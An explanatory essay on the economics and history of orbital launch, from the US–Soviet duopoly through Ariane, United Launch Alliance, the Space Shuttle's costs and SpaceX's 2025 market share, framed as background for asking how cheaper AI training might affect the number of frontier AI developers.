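# From the US–Soviet launch duopoly to SpaceX: what reusable rockets suggest about the number of AI leaders

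## How orbital launches are priced and counted

An orbital launch is a rocket flight that places a payload, usually a satellite, on a path around the Earth. In the first years after 1957, only the Soviet Union and the United States could do this. About a dozen countries have done so since, and in 2025 one private company, SpaceX, carried roughly four-fifths of the mass sent to orbit worldwide. The cost of a launch fell substantially as SpaceX grew, mainly because the company learned to land the largest part of its rocket and fly it again.

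Cheap launch left one company carrying most of the world's payload mass, even though more people can usually afford to make something when it becomes cheaper to make. Why did this happen, and would a fall in the cost of building the most capable AI systems have the same effect on the companies that build them? A frontier AI developer is an organisation that independently trains models at or near the best level of the day, not one that only rents such a model or builds products on top of it.

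Both "cheaper" and "most" can mean several things in the launch business, and the differences are large enough to change the answer.

### What it takes to reach orbit

Reaching orbit is hard because of the speed required, more than the height. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* follows the convention that space begins about 100 kilometres up. A fairly modest rocket can reach that height and fall straight back down, which is called a suborbital flight. To stay up, a payload has to move sideways so fast that the ground curves away beneath it as quickly as it falls. Close to the Earth, that means nearly eight kilometres a second. The rocket needs propellant to reach this speed and more propellant to lift that propellant, so its starting mass grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Engineers therefore build rockets in stages and drop each stage when its tanks run dry, so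 that the rocket doesn't use propellant to carry empty tanks.

The first stage, or booster, is the largest and most expensive part of a rocket. It lifts everything off the pad and through the thick lower air, then separates, and the upper stage carries the payload the rest of the way to orbit. An expendable rocket is discarded entirely after one flight. SpaceX lands the booster of its main rocket, Falcon 9, but still discards the upper stage on every flight.

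How much a rocket can lift also depends on where the payload is going. Low Earth orbit lies between roughly 160 and 2,000 kilometres up, and internet satellites work best there because signals have less distance to cover. Geostationary orbit is far higher, at about 35,800 kilometres. A satellite there keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so a television dish pointed at it never has to move. Rockets usually leave geostationary satellites on an elongated transfer orbit, and the satellites use their own engines to reach their final orbit. According to *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026), an analysis by the data company Kadoa, a rocket can lift only about half as much to that transfer orbit as to low Earth orbit. Two providers can therefore do similar work and report very different tonnages.

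### Who buys launches

A launch provider is a company or agency that builds or operates rockets and sells or supplies launches. Its customers include armed forces, which put up reconnaissance, navigation and communications satellites. The US Department of Defense expects to spend more than $18 billion on launch services and infrastructure over five years, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Science agencies such as NASA send up telescopes and probes, as well as cargo and crews for the International Space Station. Commercial satellite operators sell television, internet access or pictures of the ground. A provider may also launch satellites for its own business. SpaceX is the extreme case, since 122 of its 165 Falcon launches in 2025 carried satellites for Starlink, its internet network.

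The space research firm BryceTech counted 325 orbital launches in 2025 in its *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*. In 180 of them, a commercial rocket carried a commercial payload. In another 103, a government bought the launch from a commercial provider, and in 42 a government flew its own rocket. These figures are only a rough guide because "commercial" can be defined in different ways. BryceTech's first two groups make up 87% of launches, while *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, from the trade publication Payload, put commercially operated rockets at 70%. The most likely reason for the gap is China's state-owned manufacturers, which one can reasonably class as either companies or arms of the government.

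Many of these launches are never open to competition. The OECD's *Shifting market dynamics in the space economy* (2026) explains that governments often require national satellites to fly on national rockets, for reasons of strategy, security or industrial policy. A launch provider with its own satellites can also reserve launches for them. Launches reserved in either way are captive demand, which a foreign rocket cannot win by being cheaper.

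### Price, cost and marginal cost

The launch price is what a customer pays. The launch cost is what the provider spends on a launch, including a share of its fixed costs. The marginal cost is what one more launch costs a provider that already has its factories, pads and boosters. People often use these terms interchangeably, even within a single paragraph, which causes serious confusion.

Take an invented provider whose factories, pads, boosters and permanent staff cost $500 million a year. Each extra flight adds $20 million for a new upper stage, propellant and the work of getting the booster ready again. If F is the yearly fixed cost, m the marginal cost and n the flight rate (the number of launches in a year), then

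launch cost = F/n + m.

A launch costs the provider an average of $70 million at 10 flights a year and $25 million at 100, although the marginal cost is $20 million in both cases. Suppose customers will pay $65 million, a little less than the price of a launch on the next-best rocket. Customers pay the same price at either flight rate, so the provider loses $5 million per launch at 10 flights a year and makes $40 million per launch at 100.

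This also explains why a provider with idle capacity may sell launches well below their full cost for a while, which would otherwise look reckless. Any price above marginal cost leaves the provider better off than keeping the rocket on the ground. It cannot do this indefinitely unless somebody, usually a government, covers its fixed costs.

SpaceX's accounts show a real case similar to the invented one. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus SpaceX filed before offering shares to the public, treats boosters as long-lived property and spreads their cost over time, but charges each upper stage to the flight that uses it up. In 2025, greater reuse cut the depreciation charged to the launch business by $240 million, which lowered the cost of each launch. The average price per customer launch stayed about the same as in 2024, so SpaceX kept the saving, at least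 that year. A provider's prices can therefore be a poor guide to its costs, and a fall in cost may not reach customers promptly.

The prospectus gives outsiders an unusual amount of information, but they still can't calculate the cost of a Falcon 9 flight by dividing the launch segment's costs by the number of launches. SpaceX records no internal revenue when it launches Starlink satellites, and it adds the cost of those flights to the value of the satellites on its balance sheet. The segment's costs also include other items, such as the Dragon capsules that carry crews and cargo.

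Most providers don't publish their costs, and many don't publish their prices either. SpaceX sells launches on fixed-price contracts, according to the prospectus, and under such contracts the provider keeps whatever it saves. Disclosing a provider's costs would threaten that profit, because customers would bargain harder and rivals would know how low to bid. Government buyers have tended to accept the secrecy. In Roll Call's *Air Force, SpaceX mum about sky-high rocket costs* (2020), an Air Force spokeswoman answered a question about a spy-satellite launch by saying that "individual launch prices are proprietary to each company".

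SpaceX broke with the industry's habits by advertising prices for its Falcon rockets, but the journalist Jeff Foust points out that it still charges customers different amounts. In work covered by Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025), the NASA analyst Moon Kim argues that the lowest advertised prices are a poor guide to what customers pay, since many of them need extra safety checks, assurance or custom work. The OECD estimates the whole launch market in 2025 at $12–16 billion. That is a wide range for an industry with a few hundred sales a year, which suggests that outsiders have little information about those sales.

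### Four measures of market share

Because prices are mostly hidden, analysts count physical things. The easiest to count is the number of rockets each provider launched, but this treats a small rocket carrying one small satellite the same as a full Falcon 9. Counting spacecraft corrects for that, but treats a satellite the size of a shoebox the same as one that weighs six tonnes. Mass to orbit, the total mass of payload placed in orbit in a period, comes closest to measuring how much transport a provider supplied. Analysts can also count only the contracts open to competition, meaning those for which more than one provider could have bid. A provider's share of these contracts is the best evidence of whether customers choose it, but is by far the hardest figure to find.

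BryceTech's figures for 2025 cover the first three.

| Measure | World | SpaceX | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | 325 | 165 | 51% |
| Spacecraft | 4,544 | 3,854 | 85% |
| Mass to orbit | 2,712 tonnes | 2,225 tonnes | 82% |

China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the main state manufacturer, came second in launches with 68. Rocket Lab, a US company that flies small rockets mostly from New Zealand, made 18, and Russia's Roscosmos made 17.

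SpaceX made half the launches but carried four-fifths of the mass because its loads were larger, averaging about 13.5 tonnes a launch. All the other providers together carried 487 tonnes on 160 launches, or about 3 tonnes each. The rest of the industry also grew in 2025. Launches rose about 25% from 2024 and the number of spacecraft rose 54%, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026).

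The OECD's totals differ slightly, at 329 launches and around 4,900 objects, with the United States responsible for 55% of the launches and 87% of the objects. Published launch counts for 2025 range from about 320 to 329, and a few decisions about what to include explain nearly all of the difference.

The count of 329 comes from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, whose public catalogue underlies the OECD's figures. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* lists 329 attempts, of which 321 reached orbit or came close enough for McDowell to count them. The attempts include five tests of Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is developing. SpaceX deliberately kept those flights just short of orbit, so Foust (2026), in *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*, left them out and arrived at 324. BryceTech has 93 Chinese launches where Foust has 92, and that makes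 325. (Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) reports that McDowell's total contains only three of the Starship tests. The country figures add up to 329 only with all five.)

Most of the gap in the American share comes from how Rocket Lab's launches are counted. McDowell's US total of 181 leaves out the company's 17 launches from New Zealand, whereas BryceTech assigns every launch to the provider's home country. Subtracting the five Starship tests from 181 and adding the 17 gives BryceTech's 193, or 59% of its world total. SpaceX made about half of the world's launches on any of these counts.

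The mass figures deserve more suspicion, because owners do not always disclose what a satellite weighs and BryceTech fills the gaps with estimates. A check by hand is possible, though. SpaceX reports that it carried 2,213 tonnes to orbit in 2025, a number that the company compiled from its own records. Set against BryceTech's world total of about 2.7 million kilograms:

2,213 ÷ 2,712 ≈ 0.82.

That agrees with BryceTech's own 82%. Kadoa, working from McDowell's catalogue, gets 2,330 tonnes for SpaceX and 537 for everyone else, which is 81%. The totals, however, are not interchangeable. Jonathan's Space Pages gives 3,194 tonnes for the world in 2025, apparently because it includes the mass of the Starship vehicles. Dividing SpaceX's 2,213 tonnes by that total lowers its share to 69%, but only because the two figures are counted differently.

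Measuring by tonnage also favors providers that fly mostly to low Earth orbit, as SpaceX does. Kadoa notes that 79% of the mass European rockets have ever launched went to geostationary transfer orbit, which takes about twice as much launch capacity per tonne as low Earth orbit. Adjusting for this would narrow SpaceX's lead over Europe but not come close to closing it, since Europe made only eight launch attempts in 2025.

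SpaceX's four-fifths share also varies over time. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX carried 491 of 733 tonnes, or 67%, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). Shares fluctuate from quarter to quarter, and Kadoa's figures for January to mid-November imply about 77%, though many of the year's masses are still provisional. The 2025 share looks high by comparison, but SpaceX's lead remains very large.

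There is no comparable world table for contracts open to competition, because the terms are mostly private and deciding which contracts count as open is a matter of judgement. SpaceX's prospectus helps by separating "customer" launches from internal ones, but a customer launch is any launch whose main payload belongs to somebody else. That can include American military satellites that no European or Chinese rocket would be allowed to carry. Providers can compete to launch a commercial television satellite, at least where export rules permit a choice of rocket, and the winner has to offer something its rivals can't match.

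## From two launching states to many, 1957–2006

In the first two decades of spaceflight, hardly any launches were open to that kind of competition. Governments owned nearly all the rockets, most of which had begun as weapons.

### Missiles that could reach orbit

The R-7 was a Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket for delivering a nuclear warhead to another continent. It first flew its full range on 21 August 1957. On 4 October, a modified R-7 put Sputnik 1, the first satellite, into orbit. The step from missile to satellite launcher was short because a warhead on its way to another continent already travels at about seven kilometres a second, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit. A missile with that range can reach orbit if it carries a lighter load or gains an extra stage.

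The R-7 was also very large. Early Soviet warheads were extremely heavy, and Soviet missiles were so inaccurate that they needed a bomb of several megatons to be sure of destroying a city. Soviet designers therefore built big, cheap, rather inefficient rockets that could lift thousands of pounds. These designs were still the mainstay of Soviet satellite launches in the 1980s.

The United States chose Vanguard, a Navy project, to launch its first satellite, but the first American rocket to succeed was a modified Army missile, the Jupiter-C, which put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. *Space Launch Vehicles*, a briefing for the US Congress (Smith, 2003), recounts how the Defense Department then developed three families of launcher, Atlas, Delta and Titan, from its ballistic missiles.

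Missile budgets paid for much of what a satellite launcher needs, including engines, factories and test ranges, so a state with an intercontinental missile could add a launcher for a modest extra sum. Starting without a missile meant paying for everything, which only the Soviet Union and the United States could afford in the 1950s. The two countries controlled most of the world's research money and trained research staff. Even in the mid-1960s, western Europe's combined space spending was a small fraction of America's.

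Britain came closest among the other countries, but it still struggled. According to a history published by the European Space Agency (ESA), early British discussions of a ballistic missile produced little because the technology was expensive, nuclear warheads were heavy, and the Royal Air Force saw missiles as a threat to its bombers. A 1953 review apparently concluded that Britain could manage an intermediate-range missile, particularly with American help. That missile, Blue Streak, never entered military service, and Britain offered it to its neighbours as the first stage of a European satellite launcher.

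From 1957 through 1964, the two superpowers made every successful orbital launch. The United States made 207 and the Soviet Union 82, according to *World Record of Space Launches Successful in Attaining Earth Orbit or Beyond*, a US government table.

### The states that followed

France ended the duopoly in November 1965. According to the OECD, which is also the source for the years below, 12 countries had reached orbit on their own rockets by mid-2026. Most of these states had several motives, so the last column is a judgement about which mattered most.

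| State | First reached orbit | Rocket | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1957 | R-7 | Deterrence, then prestige |
| United States | 1958 | Jupiter-C | Deterrence, reconnaissance and prestige |
| France | 1965 | Diamant A | Deterrence independent of the United States |
| Japan | 1970 | Lambda-4S | Science and technical independence |
| China | 1970 | Long March 1 | Deterrence and prestige |
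| United Kingdom | 1971 | Black Arrow | Technical independence |
| India | 1980 | SLV | Technical independence |
| Israel | 1988 | Shavit | Reconnaissance |
| Iran | 2009 | Safir | Missile technology and prestige |
| North Korea | 2012 | Unha-3 | Missile technology and prestige |
| New Zealand | 2018 | Electron | Commerce |
| South Korea | 2022 | Nuri | Technical independence |

France developed its launcher and its nuclear deterrent together. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958 and sped up work on rockets and warheads. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, launched its first satellite from Algeria in 1965 and began testing nuclear ballistic missiles in 1967.

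Japan had no missile programme to draw on. Researchers at the University of Tokyo developed its first launcher from the small rockets they used to study the upper atmosphere. India reversed the usual order by building a satellite launcher first and later using its first stage in the Agni missile.

Israel is the clearest example of a state giving up payload for independence. It launches westward over the Mediterranean so that spent stages don't fall on its neighbours. Flying against the Earth's rotation reduces the payload its rocket can carry, but Israel accepted this because it wanted reconnaissance satellites that no other government could delay or refuse to launch.

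Britain is the only country on the list that ended its programme the same year it made its first and only successful orbital launch, from Australia. British governments had long doubted that a European rocket could match American ones on cost. New Zealand is unusual because it is on the list through a private company, Rocket Lab.

Even this list depends on what counts as a country's own rocket. Starting in 1967, Italy launched satellites from a platform off Kenya, but on American Scout rockets. South Korea reached orbit in 2013 using a Russian first stage, but the OECD counts from its first success with an entirely Korean rocket. Some lists add Italy for its leading part in Vega, a small European launcher that first flew in 2012. Germany now has a claim as well, because the eight-year-old German company Isar Aerospace reached orbit from Norway on 5 September 2026, as ESA's *Isar Aerospace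 achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026) reports.

### Being able to launch and launching often

A state has a launch capability if it can put a satellite into orbit on a rocket it controls. Its share is the fraction of the world's launches that it makes. The list above records only capability, and Britain's one launch earns it the same single line as the Soviet Union's thousands. The US government table gives these numbers of successful launches:

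| Launches by | 1970 | 1985 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 81 | 98 | 25 |
| United States | 28 | 17 | 32 |
| France, later ESA | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy, on an American rocket | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 114 | 121 | 72 |
| Share of the two superpowers | 96% | 95% | 79% |

Five states had reached orbit by the end of 1970 and seven by 1985, but the US and Soviet share of launches barely changed. By 1996 it had fallen to 79%, mainly because the Soviet programme collapsed. Launches by all other states rose from 6 in 1985 to 15 in 1996. If the United States and Russia had still made 115 launches between them, those 15 would have been about 12% of the world total instead of 21%.

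Launch counts also exaggerate the Soviet lead. Many Soviet reconnaissance satellites worked for only a few weeks and needed constant replacement, while American satellites came to last for years. The United States made 73 launches in 1966 and only 17 in 1985, but its satellites still did most of what they had done before.

Launches remained concentrated in two states after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 2025 the United States and China made 83% of the world's launches, according to the OECD. That is slightly more than the leading two states' share in 1996, although four more states had reached orbit since then.

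Far more countries have owned a satellite than can launch one. By the end of 2025, 109 countries had put at least one satellite into orbit, and as many got their first in the last fifteen years as in the previous five decades. Nearly all of them bought or were given a place on someone else's rocket. This works as long as the rocket's owner is willing to launch the satellite. Western Europe built its own launcher largely because it doubted that the United States would launch European satellites.

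### Symphonie and the decision to build Ariane

In June 1967, according to an ESA chronology, France and West Germany agreed to develop an experimental communications satellite called Symphonie. They hoped to launch it on Europa, the rocket that used Britain's Blue Streak as its first stage. The European Launcher Development Organisation, a group of governments formally established in February 1964, ran Europa, and its members argued about cost for years. The improved Europa II failed in November 1971, and they cancelled it in April 1973, which left Symphonie needing a foreign rocket.

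The United States was wary of helping. In 1964 it had led the creation of Intelsat, an international organisation to run a single worldwide network of communications satellites. Votes in Intelsat depended on investment. The American member, the company Comsat, began with 61% and the European members together had 30%, so Comsat could block any decision. American industry also did most of the work. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money there.

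A separate European network would threaten this arrangement. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson approved a directive barring American agencies from giving foreign countries help that would significantly encourage them to develop their own communications satellite systems. Recipients of any satellite or rocket assistance had to promise in writing to use it within Intelsat's rules. The Johnson administration relaxed the wording slightly in 1967.

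Symphonie's directors tested the policy in 1968 by asking NASA for two launches. NASA replied that it would provide them for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The directors concluded that the United States would not launch a European satellite that earned money.

American terms then changed repeatedly. In October 1970 a senior State Department official, U. Alexis Johnson, told European negotiators that the United States would launch a regional communications satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it. The Europeans took this to mean that opponents would need a two-thirds majority, so Europe would need the support of only a little more than a third of the members. In February 1971 Johnson wrote again to say that the satellite would need a two-thirds majority in favour. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the tougher rule.

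NASA had meanwhile offered Europe a part in developing the Space Shuttle, hoping Europe would drop its own rocket. Europe would have to contribute at least 10% of the projected $10 billion cost, or about $1 billion. Europe's chief negotiator, Théo Lefèvre, pointed out that developing a European launcher would cost about the same. Europe could not afford both, and a share in the Shuttle came with no firm promise that America would launch whatever Europe wanted.

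On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten European countries approved a new launcher, soon named Ariane. *The genesis of Ariane 1*, an account by the rocket's manufacturer, ArianeGroup, attributes the decision to an American refusal to launch the Symphonie satellites "without a draconian non-compete clause". NASA did launch them, in December 1974 and August 1975, under an agreement signed in June 1974, almost a year after the ministers' decision. As Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains, the agreement allowed experimental and humanitarian uses but ruled out commercial ones, which ended Symphonie's prospects as a competitor to Intelsat.

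Symphonie was one of several causes. *Ariane*, an article from the rocket's early years, adds European pride, the business case and the American plan to stop making expendable rockets. Venditti (2019), writing about European integration, emphasises that European countries struggled to compete in a US-dominated aerospace market unless they pooled their resources. France had wanted an independent launcher since de Gaulle's time, whatever NASA offered, while Britain was sceptical and West Germany was more interested in working with NASA. The dispute over Symphonie probably mattered most because it gave France an argument that its reluctant partners found hard to answer.

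### Ariane's commercial lead

Ariane first flew in December 1979. In March 1980 its backers founded a company, Arianespace, solely to market, produce and operate the rocket. The French space agency owned part of it, and European aerospace companies and banks owned the rest. European governments paid for Ariane's development through ESA, so Arianespace did not have to recover that cost from its customers.

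Arianespace needed customers outside government. American policy reserved US government satellites for American rockets, which guaranteed those rockets a large market. Europe had no equivalent. Smith explains that ESA's member governments had agreed to pay a surcharge of as much as 15–20% when they chose Ariane, and some bought American launches instead to save money. They did not negotiate a lower surcharge until 1995.

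Ariane suited the main commercial market of the time, television and telephone satellites in geostationary orbit. That orbit lies above the equator, and Ariane's launch site at Kourou in French Guiana is about five degrees north of the equator. A rocket launched from there gets a bigger boost from the Earth's rotation than one launched from Florida, and the satellite needs less fuel to align its orbit with the equator. Ariane could also carry two large satellites at once, so two customers could share the cost of a flight.

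Ariane had advantages besides price. Industry analysts cited in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's history of the rocket credited its success to good service and flexibility, including a launch site where commercial satellites did not have to wait behind military or crewed missions. They thought Ariane might not be the cheapest launcher, even with two satellites aboard.

Ariane's strongest competitor also left the market. The United States had been retiring its expendable rockets because it planned to launch nearly everything on the Space Shuttle, and in January 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded. Writing shortly after the accident, in an assessment published much later, Strand (2012) reported that Arianespace had undercut NASA's prices and predicted that its share might rise to two-thirds over the next decade. He expected most of that gain to come from NASA's shrinking commercial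 service. The three remaining shuttles could make at most 18 flights a year, and the US government would need many of them. President Ronald Reagan then barred most commercial satellites from the Shuttle, which gave American rocket companies a chance to compete, but some of their production lines had already begun to close.

Subsidies on both sides make it hard to say how much of Ariane's success came from lower costs. In 1985 the American company Transpace Carriers complained that European governments were subsidising Ariane unfairly. The US trade representative investigated and found that Europe priced its launches no differently from the United States, which then sold most of its commercial launches on the government-owned Shuttle.

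By the mid-1990s Arianespace, Europe's launch company, held more than half of the world's commercial launch market, but Europe made only 10 of the world's 72 successful launches in 1996, or 14%. The two shares differ so much because most launches were captive demand and the commercial market was small. According to FAA (2003), a review by the agency that licenses American commercial launches, the world averaged only 18 commercial launches a year to geostationary-type orbits between 1999 and 2003.

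Arianespace was not secure even with a majority of such a small market. A new, more powerful version of its Ariane 5 rocket failed in 2002, when demand was weak. In May 2003 European ministers approved €960 million to return that version to flight and to buy Ariane 5 rockets through 2009. They wanted Europe to keep its ability to launch, which commercial sales alone could no longer fund.

### Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian rockets

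American companies and Arianespace soon faced competitors whose costs nobody in the West could check. In September 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch three American-built satellites, on condition that China priced its launches "on a par" with Western companies. A six-year agreement in January 1989 limited the number of commercial satellites China could launch. The United States could enforce the agreement because nearly every commercial satellite was American or contained American parts, so it needed an American export licence.

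Nobody had settled what "on a par" meant. In 1990 China signed a contract to launch a satellite for Arabsat, a consortium of Arab states, for $25 million, well below what many considered a Western price. Arianespace asked the French and American governments to block the satellite's export. China replied that its costs really were low and that it was following normal rules about which costs to include in a price. Arabsat dropped the contract in 1991 and hired Arianespace instead, so the governments never had to decide who was right.

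Politics and accidents hurt China's launch business at least as much as the quotas did. Washington suspended satellite exports after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over Chinese missile sales. In January 1995, debris from a failed Chinese launch killed six people. In February 1996, a Long March 3B carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed seconds after liftoff. China reported another six deaths, though other estimates were higher. Intelsat and other customers cancelled contracts.

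After the 1996 crash, Space Systems/Loral, the American company that had built the satellite, took part in a review of China's explanation, and the Chinese received a copy of the report before the State Department did. A classified Pentagon report allegedly concluded that help from Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had made Chinese nuclear missiles more reliable. Both companies denied breaking the terms of their licences. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay a $14 million fine and to spend $6 million on stricter export controls. The launch agreement with China had expired at the end of 2001, but Washington kept its stronger control, the requirement that American satellites have licences.

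Russia and Ukraine entered the market with idle factories. Soviet rocket makers had supplied nearly a hundred launches a year, but by 1996 Russia was launching only 25 times a year. Because the plants and pads were already built, any foreign sale above marginal cost was worth making. The United States negotiated quotas with both countries, again because it thought companies in economies without market prices could undercut Western ones unfairly.

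Western companies soon found it more profitable to sell these rockets than to compete against them. Lockheed Martin marketed Russia's Proton through a joint venture. Boeing joined Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies in Sea Launch, which began launching the Ukrainian-built Zenit from a floating platform in the Pacific in 1999. Arianespace sold Russia's Soyuz. The quotas now restricted some of the companies they protected, and President Bill Clinton ended them for Russia and Ukraine in 2000. Five of the ten commercial orbital launches that the FAA expected to license in fiscal 2004 were Sea Launch Zenits.

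### Two American rocket companies become one

In the mid-1990s the Pentagon wanted new expendable rockets that would cut its launch costs by at least 25%. It planned to choose one company in 1998. But forecasters were predicting a boom in commercial launches, mainly for networks of telephone satellites in low orbit. In November 1997 the Pentagon concluded that the market could support two rockets and decided to help pay for both.

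The contracts of October 1998 depended on that boom. Boeing received $500 million towards developing its Delta IV and $1.38 billion for 19 launches. Lockheed Martin received $500 million towards developing its Atlas V and $650 million for 9 launches. Both orders come to roughly $72–73 million a launch. The companies agreed to pay the remaining development costs and expected to recover the money largely from commercial customers.

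Those customers did not appear. The satellite telephone companies Iridium, ICO and Globalstar went bankrupt, as did Orbcomm, which sold data services. Satellites also lasted longer and carried more traffic, so operators needed fewer of them. When both rockets flew successfully for the first time in 2002, the market was far smaller than their makers had planned for.

The invented provider from the previous section, with its $500 million of yearly fixed costs and $20 million marginal cost, shows why this was so costly. It spends $70 million per launch if it makes ten launches a year. If two such providers split those ten, each spends

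500/5 + 20 = $120 million per launch.

Boeing and Lockheed Martin asked the Pentagon to pay for the second set of factories and pads, and it included $157 million for "assured access to space" in its budget request for 2004. The phrase meant keeping both companies in the launch business so that the military could still launch satellites if one of the rockets was grounded.

Competition between the two was already breaking down. In July 2003 the Pentagon moved seven launches from Boeing to Lockheed Martin and barred Boeing from bidding for three more, because Boeing employees had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents during the original contest. The penalties were worth an estimated $1 billion, though Pentagon officials insisted that they still wanted Boeing to stay in the business. Just before the penalties, Boeing had withdrawn the Delta IV from the commercial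 market because it could not compete there.

In December 2006 the two companies combined their launch work for the US government in a jointly owned company, United Launch Alliance. The Pentagon supported the merger. Sharing staff and facilities removed some duplicated fixed costs, and the new company kept both the Atlas V and the Delta IV flying. If one rocket failed, the military could still use the other, but it now had to buy both from the same seller.

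## The Space Shuttle: reuse that did not lower costs

The Pentagon had depended on a single launch provider before United Launch Alliance. In the early 1980s, government policy assigned nearly all American satellites to NASA's Space Shuttle, the first orbital vehicle to fly repeatedly. The orbiter, a winged craft with three main engines and a large cargo bay, carried the crew and landed on a runway. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift it off the pad, then parachuted into the sea for NASA to recover and refill. NASA discarded only the large external tank that fed the main engines on each flight.

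NASA reused even the part of the Shuttle that reached orbit, which SpaceX still doesn't do with Falcon 9. But the Shuttle was extremely expensive to fly.

### The promise of a flight a week

After the Moon landings, NASA wanted space stations and a crewed mission to Mars, with a shuttle to serve them. President Richard Nixon rejected most of this, leaving the Shuttle with little to do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the second fatal Shuttle accident, describes how NASA made an economic case instead. NASA argued that if one reusable vehicle carried every American payload, the total cost of launching and maintaining satellites would fall dramatically. This case depended on including the military's satellites, because only the combined traffic would reach about 50 flights a year.

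White House budget officials insisted on discounting future savings by 10% a year, so a dollar saved ten years later counted as only 39 cents. NASA would spend the development money in the 1970s and collect the savings in the 1980s, so the savings had to be very large. In August 1969, the officials made their own comparison with the expendable Titan III and found that the Shuttle would break even at a discount rate of only 1.5% with 28 flights a year, or 9% with 55. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history by T. A. Heppenheimer, points out that the best way to justify the Shuttle under these rules was to forecast as many flights as possible.

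NASA hired Mathematica, a firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to analyze the Shuttle's economics. Its May 1971 study assumed that a fully reusable Shuttle with two piloted stages would fly 736 times from 1978 to 1990, or about 57 times a year. The marginal cost of each flight would be $4.6 million in 1970 dollars, less than the $5.4 million cost of a Delta rocket, which carried a thirteenth as much. The Shuttle would pay for itself at 506 flights, or 39 a year.

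Even on these assumptions, the Shuttle would not have made launching cheaper overall. Launches would cost $18.3 billion, including development, facilities and the fleet, compared with $14.7 billion using existing rockets. The projected saving came from the satellites, which would cost $25.9 billion instead of $43.6 billion. Designers could use heavier, standardised parts, and astronauts could repair satellites or bring them back to Earth for refurbishment. Satellite owners showed little interest in this. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled that by the time a satellite came up for refurbishment it was "effectively, garbage".

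The engineering hopes for reuse were more reasonable than the traffic forecasts. The X-15, a piloted rocket plane, had made 198 powered flights with three aircraft and could be ready to fly again in as little as six working days. One Apollo upper-stage engine had started 103 times without an overhaul. But the X-15 never returned from orbit, and the Shuttle's engines would run at more than three times the pressure of Apollo's.

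In May 1971 the budget office told NASA to expect at most $5 billion over five years to develop a new vehicle, so NASA had to give up the piloted, reusable first stage. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972), in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, compared the alternatives and favoured an orbiter with an expendable tank and simpler boosters. This design would cut one-off costs, including a fleet and launch sites, from $12.8 billion to about $7.5 billion, but make each flight more expensive. They calculated that it would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year. At the start of 1972, NASA told the White House that each flight would cost $7.7 million and each vehicle would last for 100 missions.

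In March 1972, NASA told Congress that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion if it made 581 flights over twelve years, or 48 a year. Senator Walter Mondale asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, to check this estimate. During the review, NASA raised its forecasts to 779 flights and $16 billion in savings. GAO could not fully assess the new figures, but its *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) discounted the earlier ones at 10%. On that basis, the Shuttle programme would cost the equivalent of $14.4 billion through 1990, compared with $14.2 billion using existing rockets and $13.4 billion using improved expendable ones. The Shuttle would become cheaper than both only if it kept flying for decades.

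The auditors also noticed that NASA expected to need fewer people to launch the Shuttle than it took to launch the Titan IIIC, a smaller, uncrewed rocket. NASA replied that economics had never been the main justification for the Shuttle.

### What each flight cost

The Shuttle flew 135 times between April 1981 and July 2011, an average of about four and a half flights a year. Its busiest year was 1985, with nine flights.

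*Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) presents the simplest full accounting, which Pielke prepared with Radford Byerly. It divides everything the government spent on the programme by the number of flights. From 1971 to 2010, the government spent $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion per flight. Leaving out the years before regular operations began in 1982 lowers the figure to about $1.2 billion per flight.

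NASA's promised $7.7 million is about $34 million in 2010 dollars, using the same inflation adjustment. The average flight in the operating years therefore cost about 35 times as much as promised. Pielke's average includes fixed costs and upgrades that an estimate for one routine flight would leave out, which explains part of the gap. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cites a narrower estimate of $140 million per flight in 1985, still seven times the promise after inflation. Dividing that year's whole Shuttle budget by its nine flights gives nearly $350 million per flight.

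A Shuttle flight also carried up to seven or eight people and could serve as a small laboratory for a week or two, so its cost can't be compared directly with that of an uncrewed rocket. But a customer launching a communications satellite had no use for the crew.

### A formula for the cost of reuse

The cost of flying a reusable rocket has four parts:

cost per flight = B/N + R + E + F/n.

B is the cost of building the reusable part, N is the number of times it flies, and R is the cost of refurbishing it after each flight. E is the cost of each flight's operations and of what the flight uses up, such as propellant and a discarded tank or stage. F and n are again the yearly fixed cost and the flight rate. The earlier formula, F/n + m, counted the boosters among the fixed costs and combined R and E in the marginal cost m. Separating these costs shows what reuse changes.

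Suppose a provider can either throw away a vehicle that costs B to build or fly it N times. Reuse saves B − B/N per flight. It also adds refurbishment and usually some fixed cost, such as workshops and recovery crews. If the extra fixed cost is ΔF a year, reuse is cheaper only when

B(1 − 1/N) > R + ΔF/n.

This leaves out the payload that a rocket gives up to carry wings, landing legs or spare propellant, which makes the real test harder.

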